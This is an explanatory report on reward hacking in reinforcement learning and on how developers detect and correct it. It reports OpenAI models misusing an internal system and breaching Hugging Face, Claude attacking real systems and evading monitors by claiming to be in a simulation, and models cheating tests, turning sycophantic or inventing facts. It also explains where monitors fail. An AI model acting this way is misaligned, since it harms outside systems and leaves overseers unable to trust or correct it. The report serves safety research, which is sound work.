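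This time the staff divided the traffic by the personality that users had chosen for ChatGPT. One personality, called Nerdy, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that contained the creature words with answers to the same training tasks that did not. The reward for sounding nerdy favoured the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

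The habit was silly and mostly harmless, but it was a reward hack, since mentioning goblins earned a high reward without making the model a better playful mentor. Like the harmful advice in Williams and colleagues' simulated therapy, it was easy to miss when counted across all conversations but obvious when counted within the right group, and developers have to guess which group that is.

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had a much more serious case, which ended with its models breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models first misused an internal system on 12 May and that the company opened a security incident on 5 July, just under eight weeks later. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gives a longer period, writing that the models had exploited the system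 for over two months before OpenAI knew. OpenAI's account also says that one team had seen signs of the misuse in late May. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know what that team had seen. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool also raised an alert on 27 June, and the on-call staff investigated it and decided that the evaluation then running could continue.

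At least two groups noticed something before the outage, but neither observation led anyone to stop the models. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run.

Finding out what training had contributed took even longer. OpenAI reviewed the models' recorded reasoning after the incident and found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that helped produce the main model involved. Training then reinforced the cheating. OpenAI was monitoring many of its large reinforcement learning runs at the time but does not say whether this was one of them. Either nobody was monitoring the run, or the monitoring failed to detect a trend that was clear in retrospect.

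### When flags arrive faster than people can check them

After discovering the problem in Sonnet 3.7 late, Anthropic built tools to look for bad habits during reinforcement learning. The tools grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment, before and during each run. But a person still had to decide what to do about each flagged environment, and by spring 2026 new faults were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them.

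A backlog like this turns a small shortage of reviewers into a long delay. Suppose the monitors flag 120 environments a week and the reviewers can resolve 100. After ten weeks, 200 flags are waiting, so a new one will wait two weeks for a decision. If flagged environments stay in use, any hack they reward has two more weeks to spread. A more sensitive monitor would lengthen the queue, unless its extra flags were unusually easy to resolve.

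Anthropic doesn't say whether the backlog contributed to its reviewers' habit of wrongly dismissing some flags, but dismissing a flag is the quickest way to shorten the queue. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing flags, which should leave fewer flawed environments in training but will probably take more of the reviewers' time.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software so that every reward and environment had to follow an agreed specification, and the people who had built the environments tested and fixed them. The company also replaced its review process, and each repaired environment had to pass the new review before entering another training run.

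During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It doesn't say how many had exploitable loopholes or how much of the training took place in them. The company already had an automated review intended to cover every environment, so either the review had missed these faults or nobody had yet acted on them.

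Some delays had causes other than a shortage of reviewers. Anthropic had also accidentally given some reward functions access to the model's private reasoning. This can make reward hacks harder to catch, although it isn't a hack itself. A model that loses reward for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to cheat without writing the plan down. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the error affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes and had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

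Redwood, a safety research group, argues that Anthropic could have caught this cheaply by reading exactly what the reward function received in 100 random episodes. The arithmetic supports it. If 8% of episodes contain the error, the chance that 100 of them include at least one is

1 − 0.92^100 ≈ 99.98%,

and the reader would see about eight on average. The reader would have to know that the reasoning was not supposed to be there. Redwood guesses, and says it is only guessing, that nobody at Anthropic was directly responsible for checking this across all the teams that build environments. It puts the work at a few hours to notice the fault and a couple of weeks of one person's time to set up a fairly reliable check.

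The same audit would almost certainly have missed an earlier error that exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, because a sample of 100 would have had less than a 1% chance of including an affected episode. According to Webull's summary of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, reasoning also leaked in at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company is aiming for less than 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, auditors would need to read about 3,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of finding at least one leak.

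A search of old records can also miss incidents, even when developers know what to look for. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which Claude had attacked real systems, and found three. In August staff found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. Anthropic then filtered 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

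Those incidents happened in evaluations and are not cases of a hack spreading in training, but they show that serious misconduct can go unread in a developer's own logs for about seven months. Automated monitors can also miss it. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the first three incidents, those that read the models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the worst case, because they accepted Claude Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation.

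### When going back is cheap

The February rollback lost little training because staff caught the behaviour while it was new. If they had found it a month later, Anthropic would have had to either discard a month of training or try to train the behaviour out. It faced something closer to that choice with Sonnet 3.7. If that model began hacking early in its training run, returning to a checkpoint from before the hacking would have meant discarding most of the run.

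Delay also gives a habit time to leave the model in which it started. OpenAI rewarded the Nerdy style only when the prompt asked for it, yet during training, goblins and gremlins increased in nearly the same proportion in answers without that prompt. The company also reused some of its models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the examples it is given. This made a loop:

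1. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain goblins.
2. The model produces more answers with goblins.
3. Some of those answers become training examples.
4. The model that learns from them uses the word more readily, with or without a reward for it.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples and found many with those words, and a further search found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The model was already trained, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to stop it from mentioning the creatures.

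Restoring an earlier checkpoint of GPT-5.4 would not have fixed GPT-5.5, because by then the habit was in a dataset. Khalifa and colleagues' experiment showed that a small share of cheating examples can prime a model to hack, so a more harmful habit could pass between generations in the same way. A developer whose deployed model supplies training data for the next one would need to know which version wrote each example. Otherwise, examples produced by the hack would remain in the training data after a rollback.

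### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training after the security incidents that came to light in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold in late August, while researchers trained and tested at smaller scale. Anthropic stopped using its higher-risk environments on unreleased models for several weeks. By the end of August, most of its reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better classifier.

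The companies used the time to add safeguards that these runs had lacked. Anthropic added a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape the training environment, and adapted it so that training would not reward the model for evading it. OpenAI made its training computers more secure and extended its monitoring. A system on Cursor's schedule would release about 67 checkpoints in two weeks. If the developer of such a system discovered a similar gap in its monitoring, it would have to pause the model's learning for that long or continue without the safeguard.

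OpenAI also aims to issue future alerts within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a concern. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which are slower and use more compute. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

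*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) calls this an automatic pause. OpenAI says that the people on call make the decision, and it lists fully autonomous shutdown as a goal. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to generate output.

If everyone meets these targets, about an hour passes between detection and a pause. In the Leetcode experiment, an hour was enough for about 67 updates, and the hack overtook honest answers after 80 to 100. For training to pause before that point, the monitor would have had to catch the hack within the first 13 to 33 updates, when it was probably still rare. An ordinary reward hack also might not set off the alarm. A fake test function doesn't cross a security boundary, so it could wait in a queue of less urgent flags.

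OpenAI has published targets for the rule but no record of response times. It says its current monitors, had they been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learnt from the incident to improve how its monitors recognise this kind of behaviour, and the next problem may look different.

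Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that AI companies need predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. He was talking about the whole industry, but his point also applies to a single training run. Each of these pauses began after something had gone wrong. A model that learns continuously would need regular pauses, whether or not anyone has seen a problem.

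### Can developers fix enough environments?

Anthropic believes that environments that allow or require cheating contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. Its main evidence is the misconduct of the model it trained on 80 hackable environments, and it suspects that its quality control has prevented worse incidents in its released models. On this view, each repair helps by removing some of the rewards that would have reinforced a hack.

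People disagree about whether repair can ever be enough. Rogero, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that preventing every form of cheating is usually not feasible and that more capable models find more ways to cheat on hard tasks. OpenAI, for example, found in its investigation that an agent in training had earned a high reward by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in its testing interface. Reviewers can check an environment for known kinds of loophole, but they can't certify that there are no others.

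Closing a loophole also does not change the model. After OpenAI rebuilt the internal system that its models had been misusing, the models found another way to misuse it the same day. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, blocking one pattern likewise led to another. Anthropic says that some flawed environments still go undetected and that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment.

One reply is that developers don't need perfect environments if cheating usually fails to pay. Suppose a hack gains one point over honest work when nobody catches it and loses k points when somebody does. If the developer catches a share c of attempts, the average gain is

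(1 − c) − kc,

which is negative once c exceeds 1/(1 + k). With a penalty equal to the gain, the developer has to catch half of all attempts. With a penalty four times as large, 20% is enough. The trouble is that this average matters only if the model can't tell the risky attempts from the safe ones. A model could learn which environments have a weak monitor, just as Williams and colleagues' model learnt which users would reward bad advice.

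Another proposal is to change which tasks the model practises on. In addition to better detection and repair, *We need to RL less* recommends tasks that the model can already solve in about four tries on average. At that rate, only about 1% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain no honest success. If the model solved the task once in 100 tries, 85% of groups would contain none, and a hack in those groups would have no honest solution to compete with. Wu and Tang's results with easier problems give this some support, though only one of their two models stayed honest. The drawback is that the model would practise less on hard problems, which developers use to teach it what it can't yet do.

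Impossible tasks seem especially dangerous. In the security evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another without permission. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

The evidence favours repairing environments but gives no reason to rely on that alone, and the case for relying on it is even weaker in online learning. Anthropic could freeze its environments, return them to the people who built them and require a new certificate for each. But a deployed assistant's tasks come from its users. Some of those tasks are impossible, and nobody can recertify a customer's codebase before the model works on it. The developer can instead repair the software that turns users' reactions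 into rewards, as Cursor did.

### What the companies leave out

Nearly all of these dates come from the companies whose training went wrong, and those companies chose what to publish. They rarely write about a fault that an engineer fixes in an afternoon, so the published cases may make repair look slower than it usually is. The cases also leave out faults that nobody has found, which have the longest detection lags. This sample is therefore too skewed to give a typical lag.

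Companies also choose when to publish. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevent misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its own training for several weeks, so the pause had probably begun before the article appeared.

Anthropic has nevertheless revealed much that it did not have to. Its August risk report described a data bug that taught Mythos 5 some undesirable behaviours it was supposed to learn to flag. The company says it caught and fixed the bug during training. In another case, Claude agents refused parts of a task, and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found the report reassuring on balance, assuming the company was not silently omitting the worst. Anthropic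 now plans to publish such findings regularly, with clear criteria for what it reports and when.

Outsiders have seen little of the training. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI and covered events from 26 June to 13 July. The first misuse dates from 12 May, so they did not cover more than six weeks of it. The Decoder reports that METR, the evaluation group where Wijk and Cotra work, wants future investigators to be able to run classifiers over a company's training data to count similar incidents. METR also suggests retraining without parts of the data to find out which parts taught the model to misbehave.

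## Experiments that filter or penalise hacks before the model learns from them

Developers cannot read every rollout before it changes the weights, but a monitor can score each one in time and flag hacks. The training program can then screen out the flagged rollouts, so that they have no direct effect on the weights. Alternatively, it can keep them in the update but penalise them by lowering their reward, so that the update favours other answers.

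### Four monitors on one loophole

Wong, Engels and Nanda tried both filtering and penalising hacks in their run_tests() environment, where the hack took over in every run that had no safeguard. They set the penalty at 3 points, which cancelled the reward for passing the tests, and trained three models for each combination of monitor and method.

When a perfect monitor used the real tests to label every hack, the hacking rate stayed at about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening. Models trained with either method also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. The researchers then flipped 10% of the labels at random, which made the monitor 90% accurate. With penalties, the hacking rate then averaged 15%, because hacking became dominant in one of the three runs.

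The researchers also tested a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It classified only 80% of rollouts correctly during training, yet when it was used to penalise hacks, the hacking rate was 0%, with no more than three hacks in any run of about 51,200 rollouts. The probe may have detected early signs of hacking. The researchers had also trained it on examples of the same hack, which a developer would not have for a new one.

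The last monitor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a judge. Its accuracy was 67% on test examples but fell to about 50% during training. It still caught 85 to 95% of hacks, but it also flagged many answers that were not hacks. Penalties based on its verdicts kept hacking below 20% in all three runs, but when the verdicts were used for screening instead, the hack took over in two of the three.

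### Why 90% accuracy was not enough

A successful hack earned 3.5 points if the monitor missed it and 0.5 if the monitor caught it. With one hack in ten slipping through, the average was

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8,

while an ordinary failure earned 0.5 at most. Hacking therefore still paid on problems the model could not solve.

False flags matter too, because they lower the reward for honest work. Suppose a hack earns D more than an honest attempt on average, the monitor flags a share c of hacks and a share f of honest attempts, and each flag costs P points. Hacking stops paying when

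P(c − f) > D.

Here P was 3, c was 0.9 and f was 0.1, so the left side was 2.4. D is 3(1 − s), where s is the share of the model's honest attempts that solve the problem. Hacking therefore had a higher expected reward than an honest attempt on any problem the model solved less than 20% of the time. Qwen's average solve rate at the start was about 20%, so many of the problems were probably below that threshold.

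The researchers calculated that a penalty of 4 points would probably have prevented this failure. It would raise the left side to 3.2, enough to deter hacking even on impossible problems, but each false flag would also do more damage.

### How screening leaks when every label is right

The perfect monitor counted an answer as a hack only if it overrode the tests and failed the real tests. An answer that overrode the tests but was correct stayed in the update and earned full reward. Training could therefore keep reinforcing the override, and some later answers that used it were wrong. A penalty is less prone to this problem, because a caught hack trains the model away from the override whenever other answers in the group score better.

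The 0.9% figure came from three runs of 200 updates. When the researchers later did ten runs of 400 updates with perfect screening, hacking emerged in four.

Screening also shrinks the batch. In one run with the probe, the program eventually dropped more than half of the rollouts. The few hacks that passed the screen then made up a large share of the remaining rollouts, and hacking became the model's dominant behaviour.

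Cursor was in effect screening when it discarded Composer's broken tool calls, and it fixed the resulting hack by switching to a penalty.

### What false flags cost

When a monitor wrongly flags a good answer, screening only removes it from training, while a penalty trains the model against it. GRPO gives each answer a single score, so the penalty discourages even the correct parts of the answer. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than those trained with penalties.

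False flags that follow a pattern can slow learning and also teach the model to avoid legitimate behaviour. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a grader rejected every answer written in English, even correct ones, and Qwen learnt to answer in Chinese. A monitor that often flagged ordinary test-writing as tampering could teach a coding assistant to stop writing tests.

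Penalties have the fewest drawbacks when hacks are easy to identify. In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzle, every hack changed a file that the model should have left alone, so a simple file comparison could catch it. They tested penalties on Qwen2.5-7B after it had learnt from the cheating examples. With the largest penalty, a caught hack still earned a quarter of the full reward, but hacking fell below 20% and the model kept getting better at solving puzzles. Adding a strict instruction not to tamper with the tests also suppressed hacking, but the model stopped solving puzzles altogether.

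### The November 2026 follow-up

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used the coding task again, with ten runs per set-up, and added two other tasks.

In the medical task, patients' questions hinted at a diagnosis that was wrong half the time. The model earned full reward for agreeing with a doctor's answer and half the reward for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient, so it could hack by being sycophantic. In the biography task, the reward counted detail twice as heavily as accuracy, and the model learnt to invent facts.

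The researchers gave the new monitors less information about the hacks. They trained the main probes on general examples of deception, sycophancy or hallucination, and gave the judge, Qwen3 235B, only a generic description of reward hacking. When they used either monitor to apply simple penalties on the coding task, most runs still ended in hacking. Artificial monitors that made random errors did as well as these monitors or better, even at 70% accuracy.

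A real monitor tends to miss the same kinds of hack each time, so training against it can teach a model to avoid detection. Random errors give the model no such pattern to learn. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, found the same difference. Random errors mostly slowed learning, while errors that the model could learn to trigger sometimes made its real performance stall or collapse, even if they were rare at first.

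The results give developers some guidance on choosing a monitor:

- **Accuracy before training predicted little.** Qwen3 235B and another judge, GLM 5.1, both classified about 85% of test examples correctly. Models trained with GLM as the judge went on to solve 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for Qwen. GLM is the more capable model, and its accuracy fell less during training.
- **A second judge added less protection than it might seem to.** In three runs where Qwen's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three judges that had played no part in the training fell by 30 to 34%. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges are worth only about two independent votes.
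- **Examples of the actual hack helped a lot.** A probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs prevented hacking entirely when the researchers repeated those runs, and suppressed it in new ones. This supports the idea that the earlier probe did well because it had learnt from the same hack.
- **Penalties could be too weak or too strong.** Small or infrequent penalties did not stop the hack. When the researchers doubled the penalty and scaled it to the probe's score, 40% of runs ended with the model giving useless answers.

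Easier problems also made the hack less likely to take over, even without a monitor. It took over every unmonitored run on the standard problems, but only 60% of runs on an easier set, where the model started with a 49% success rate. Doubling the length of those runs made almost no difference, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the hack.

Wong and colleagues used these lessons to improve the monitors for the other two tasks. They set the monitors to flag more answers, replaced some hard problems with easier ones and used a stronger judge. With the probes, they switched from penalties to screening.

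| Task and monitor | Effect of simple penalties on hacking | Effect of the improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | No reduction | Down 22.4 points, to the level of training without the loophole |
| Medical, judge | Some reduction | Down 23.2 points, to the same level |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | Down 9 points |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | Down 86.2 points, which stopped the hack |

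Some of these successes meant discarding a large share of good data. On test examples, the improved medical probe caught 75% of hacks but also flagged 48% of clean answers. At a stricter setting, it flagged only 10% of clean answers but caught just 18% of hacks. Human reviewers could not work with a 48% false-alarm rate, but an automatic filter can still be useful at that rate if the developer has data to spare.

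The improved biography judge stopped the hack, but training raised the share of the model's factual claims that were correct only from 23% to about 32%, well below the 49% it reached without the loophole. The biography probe failed because it caught only about 30% of the hacks that appeared during training, compared with 68% of those in test data.

### Lowering the reward for hack-like activations

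Wu and Tang looked for a signal that would not require examples of the hack. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday matters outside coding. In each pair, one sentence described taking an illegitimate shortcut and the other described doing the job properly. The average difference between the model's activations for the two kinds of sentence gave them a "shortcut direction". During training, the program used it in three steps:

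1. It measured how strongly each rollout's activations pointed in the shortcut direction.
2. It compared that score with the scores of other rollouts for the same problem.
3. If the score was above average, it reduced the rollout's reward before GRPO calculated the advantages.

Wu and Tang call this Advantage Modification. The version that worked best multiplied the reward of each above-average rollout by

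1 − 2/(1 + e^(−z)),

where z is the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the group's average. A hack worth 3.5 points with a z of 1 would end up with about −1.6. The method is therefore a penalty that grows with both the reward and the strength of the signal.

| Model | Hacking with no safeguard | Hacking with judge penalty | Hacking with Advantage Modification | Problems solved with no safeguard | Problems solved with judge penalty | Problems solved with Advantage Modification |
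|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 31.6% | 24.9% | 1.2% | 8.1% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 23.6% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | Not tested | 18.1% | 11.5% | Not tested | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | Not tested | 16.0% | 14.0% | Not tested | 24.5% |

The method did better than the judge and had almost no downside when there was no loophole. But the final models still hacked in 15 to 25% of test answers, which would be a serious fault in a released product. Wu and Tang chose the shortcut direction because it tracked this hack better than directions for deception or for awareness of being evaluated. A different hack might need a different direction, and developers would not know in advance which one to use.

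*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalises changes in how the model predicts the text of the prompt, but leaves its answers free to change. The penalty is meant to keep the model's representation of the task from changing during training. It kept hacking rates below 3% in three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%. The method doesn't need a monitor to detect hacks, so it avoids the errors a monitor would make, but three tasks are too few to show that it would work on loopholes in general.

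### Inoculation prompting and hacking rates

Inoculation prompting, which gives the model permission to hack during training, has been better at limiting other misconduct than at preventing the hack itself. In the run_tests() environment, Wong, Engels and Nanda tried prompts that made passing the tests the only goal, asked the model to look for flaws in the environment, or described the loophole outright. They then removed the prompts and measured how often the models hacked.

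Some runs ended with low hacking rates, while in others the model learnt the hack almost completely. The prompt that protected best against hacking also harmed coding performance the most. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) likewise describes the protection against hacking in reinforcement learning as partial.

The method had looked better in Wichers and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, where it even increased a small Qwen model's share of correct solutions. That model was learning to imitate a fixed set of answers, whereas a model in reinforcement learning keeps producing new hacks and earning rewards for them.

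Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog lists two other weaknesses in the fine-tuning results. Developers cannot reliably predict which prompts will work, and in some cases more passes through the data weakened the effect. If this weakening also happens in reinforcement learning, it would be a particular concern for a model that never stops training.

### How well this would carry over to live use

A monitor could fit into a live cycle, since it would only have to score the collected rollouts before the next update. But choosing and checking one would be much harder than in these experiments. The perfect monitors relied on hidden tests, and even the improved medical and biography monitors used labelled examples from their own tasks to set their thresholds. A developer working with users' requests would have few such labels, so it could only estimate how many hacks a monitor missed.

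Those estimates would also go out of date as models improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without an answer key that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model, but only 17% from a stronger one. Anthropic says that monitoring and reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning gets harder as models advance. The models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters.

New hacks are also a problem, as the biography probe's poor results suggest. Some hacks, such as Composer's excessive clarifying questions, show up only across many conversations, so a monitor that judged one rollout at a time would have little to flag.

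Noise in users' reactions makes hacking easier to deter, but it also makes the monitor's biases matter more. If users accept 60% of hacked edits and 50% of honest ones, D is only 0.1. With a penalty as large as the reward for one acceptance, even a monitor that flagged 75% of hacks and 48% of honest edits would make hacking unprofitable. But if the monitor wrongly flagged one honest coding style 10 percentage points more often than another, that would cancel out a 10-point advantage in acceptance. Training might then favour the style that was flagged less often over the one that users preferred.

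Wu and Tang's method would need changes too, because it compares several answers to the same prompt and a live request usually produces only one. Comparing scores across different requests would confuse signs of hacking with differences in topic and difficulty.

Finally, a monitor can flag fewer answers even though the risk of hacking remains. In one of Wong and colleagues' runs, a very sensitive probe flagged about 60% of answers at first and almost none by the end, and the model never hacked. But when tested on known hacks using the trained model's activations, the probe caught only 48% of them, down from 89% before training. A developer who saw flags decline in a live system would need to keep a set of known hacks and test the monitor on them after each round of updates.

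## How often review would have to happen

To correct a hack in time, developers have to respond before it takes over. While the hack is still too rare for anyone to find, that waiting time counts towards both the detection lag and the correction window. Subtracting it from both leaves a condition that developers can use to schedule reviews:

time between reviews + time to investigate and repair < time from detectable to dominant.

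The full time between reviews counts because, in the worst case, the hack becomes detectable just after a review has ended.

### From updates to hours

Suppose a deployed coding assistant has a loophole that takes over as quickly as the one in the Leetcode experiment, after 80 to 100 updates. That would take about 17 to 21 days with an update every five hours, as at Cursor, or 13 to 17 hours with an update every ten minutes.

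For most of that time there is little to notice. The table uses the growth laws to show how much time is left before the hack reaches half of all responses, for a takeover that starts from 0.1% of responses and lasts 100 updates.

| Growth law | Five-hour updates, alarm at 1% | Five-hour updates, alarm at 10% | Ten-minute updates, alarm at 1% | Ten-minute updates, alarm at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
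| Plain policy gradient | 2.2 days | 7 hours | 1.8 hours | 13 minutes |
| Rewards normalised within large groups | 6.5 days | 42 hours | 5.2 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Log-odds rising at constant speed | 14 days | 6.6 days | 11 hours | 5.3 hours |

Suppose the developers need one day to confirm the hack, correct the reward and restore sound weights. This is optimistic, because OpenAI took about a day just to restore an old version of GPT-4o. With five-hour updates and an alarm at 1%, the developers would have 29 hours to spare even under the plain law, so a daily review would be enough. With an alarm at 10%, they would have too little time for the repair under the plain law. With ten-minute updates, every figure in the table is shorter than a day, so no review schedule would work unless the developers stopped the updates while they investigated.

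In one of Prime Intellect's hidden-word experiments, the rewarded word went from appearing in almost no responses to about half of them in roughly 20 updates. That would take just over four days if the model were updated every five hours, or a little over three hours if it were updated every ten minutes.

A weekly review would cover about 34 updates in the slower system and 1,008 in the faster one. Developers should therefore schedule reviews by the number of updates and convert that number into hours only to plan staffing.

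### Why counting updates is not enough

The example illustrates the condition and is not a forecast for a real system. How much an update changes a model depends on the learning rate, the amount of data and how noisy the rewards are. In Deng and colleagues' usual set-up, one update used fewer than 800,000 tokens, counting prompts and answers. Composer's five-hour cycle uses billions of tokens, and Jackson and colleagues don't say whether Cursor applies them in one update or several.

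Even under the same settings, the time hacking takes to take over varies from run to run. A developer who scheduled review around the median time would be too late in about half of runs. Deng and colleagues also predict the 20th percentile, which is a safer basis for a schedule, although review would still come too late in one run out of five.

Developers should also hold a review whenever the model's behaviour has changed by a set amount, however few updates that took. They could give every checkpoint the same requests and track simple measures, such as how often the model edits files, asks questions or changes tests. Cursor noticed one of Composer's hacks because the model's editing rate was falling.

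Such measures can sometimes expose a hack that nobody is looking for. When Prime Intellect rewarded the word "Tuesday" in stories about an ancient forest, nine other tracked words changed in frequency by more than 5 percentage points. "Iron", for example, rose by 20 points because the model had started writing a different kind of story. But rewarding "copper" had almost no side effects, since copper keys and copper-coloured leaves fit easily into a forest story.

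Questioning the model may give an earlier warning. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems whose tests had three loopholes. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a solution and asked whether the solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how the model might exploit the tests. Two other language models scored the replies. The scores rose before hacking became frequent, and when a checkpoint had a high score but little hacking, the model hacked often later in training.

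A rise in this score could trigger a review before the hack reaches 1%. It would not prove that the model was hacking, because a model can learn a grader's weaknesses without exploiting them. When Beigi and colleagues switched to rewards from accurate tests, hacking fell but the scores stayed high. Hacking returned quickly when they restored the flawed tests, so a high score after a repair is a reason to keep reviewing often.

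### How many transcripts to read

If a share p of transcripts contain the hack, a random sample of about 3/p transcripts has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. That means 30 transcripts if the share is 10%, 300 if it is 1% and 3,000 if it is 0.1%. These sample sizes are enough only if the reader recognises the hack every time it appears. A reader who recognises it half the time needs twice as many transcripts.

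Showing that a hack is spreading takes far more reading. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% at the usual 5% significance level, reviewers would need about 23,500 transcripts from each of two checkpoints. Under the plain law, that rise takes half the time of the whole climb. Developers should therefore act on a confirmed hack without waiting to measure its growth.

By the same arithmetic, a small clean sample rules out little. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests new versions of its customer-service agents on 100 simulated conversations, which takes less than ten minutes. The tests have caught failed tool calls, among other faults. But even if no conversation contains a hack, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, the plain law would leave only about 19 hours with five-hour updates, or 39 minutes with ten-minute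 updates. Nubank also uses mock versions of any tools that could change real data, so the tests would miss a hack that depends on the real tool's behaviour.

Simulations can also use real conversations. OpenAI has started replaying past conversations with a candidate model before release, a method Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. In a study of GPT-5.4, the replays predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for types of misbehaviour whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying lets a developer choose the sample size before any user sees the new checkpoint, but Williams, Sheahan and colleagues note that finding the misbehaviour in the replies still requires a sensitive enough method.

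### How much work the flags create

A monitor can reduce the number of interactions people have to read, but they also have to check its false alarms. Suppose the assistant handles a million interactions between reviews and 0.1% of them are hacks. A monitor that catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest interactions would flag 10,890 interactions, of which 900 would be hacks. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 907 hours, or a week's work for 23 people.

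Reviewers can discover the hack by checking a random sample of flags. About one flag in 12 is real, so a sample of 35 has a 95% chance of including at least one real flag, and takes about three hours to read. Without the monitor, they would have to read 3,000 transcripts for the same chance, which would take 250 hours. This works only if the monitor can detect the hack. If a new hack looks no more suspicious than honest work, only about one flag in 1,000 will be real. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of transcripts that the monitor did not flag.

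Grouping similar flags also reduces review time, because training tends to produce many copies of the same trick. If software sorted the 10,890 flags into 200 clusters and reviewers read three from each, the job would take 50 hours. But a cluster may mix hacks with honest work. If half the flags in a cluster were hacks, reviewers who read three at random would miss all the hacks one time in eight.

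Reviewers could also start with the tasks from which a hack is most likely to spread. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to rank training problems by how much a hack on each encouraged hacks on the others. For the top-ranked problem, they show an answer that returned memorised results for three grid sizes and zero for everything else. The problems where models hacked most often did not necessarily spread hacking the most.

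A 1% false-alarm rate may also be too pessimistic for serious misconduct. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and received about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from its own deliberate tests. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 83 hours. The low number of alerts doesn't show how many problems the monitor missed. OpenAI says the monitor flagged everything employees had reported separately, but those reports cover only problems that people noticed.

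### Estimating hacks too rare to sample

If a model hacks once per million interactions, reviewers would need to read about three million transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing a hack. Importance sampling tries to avoid this by sampling from a changed model that produces the rare behaviour more often, then correcting for the change. If the changed model produces a response a thousand times as often as the original does, each occurrence of that response counts as a thousandth of an occurrence.

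The method can work well, but only if the developer knows which harm to look for. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered models' internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. But the estimates apply to particular requests, and innocent rewording could change a probability by several orders of magnitude.

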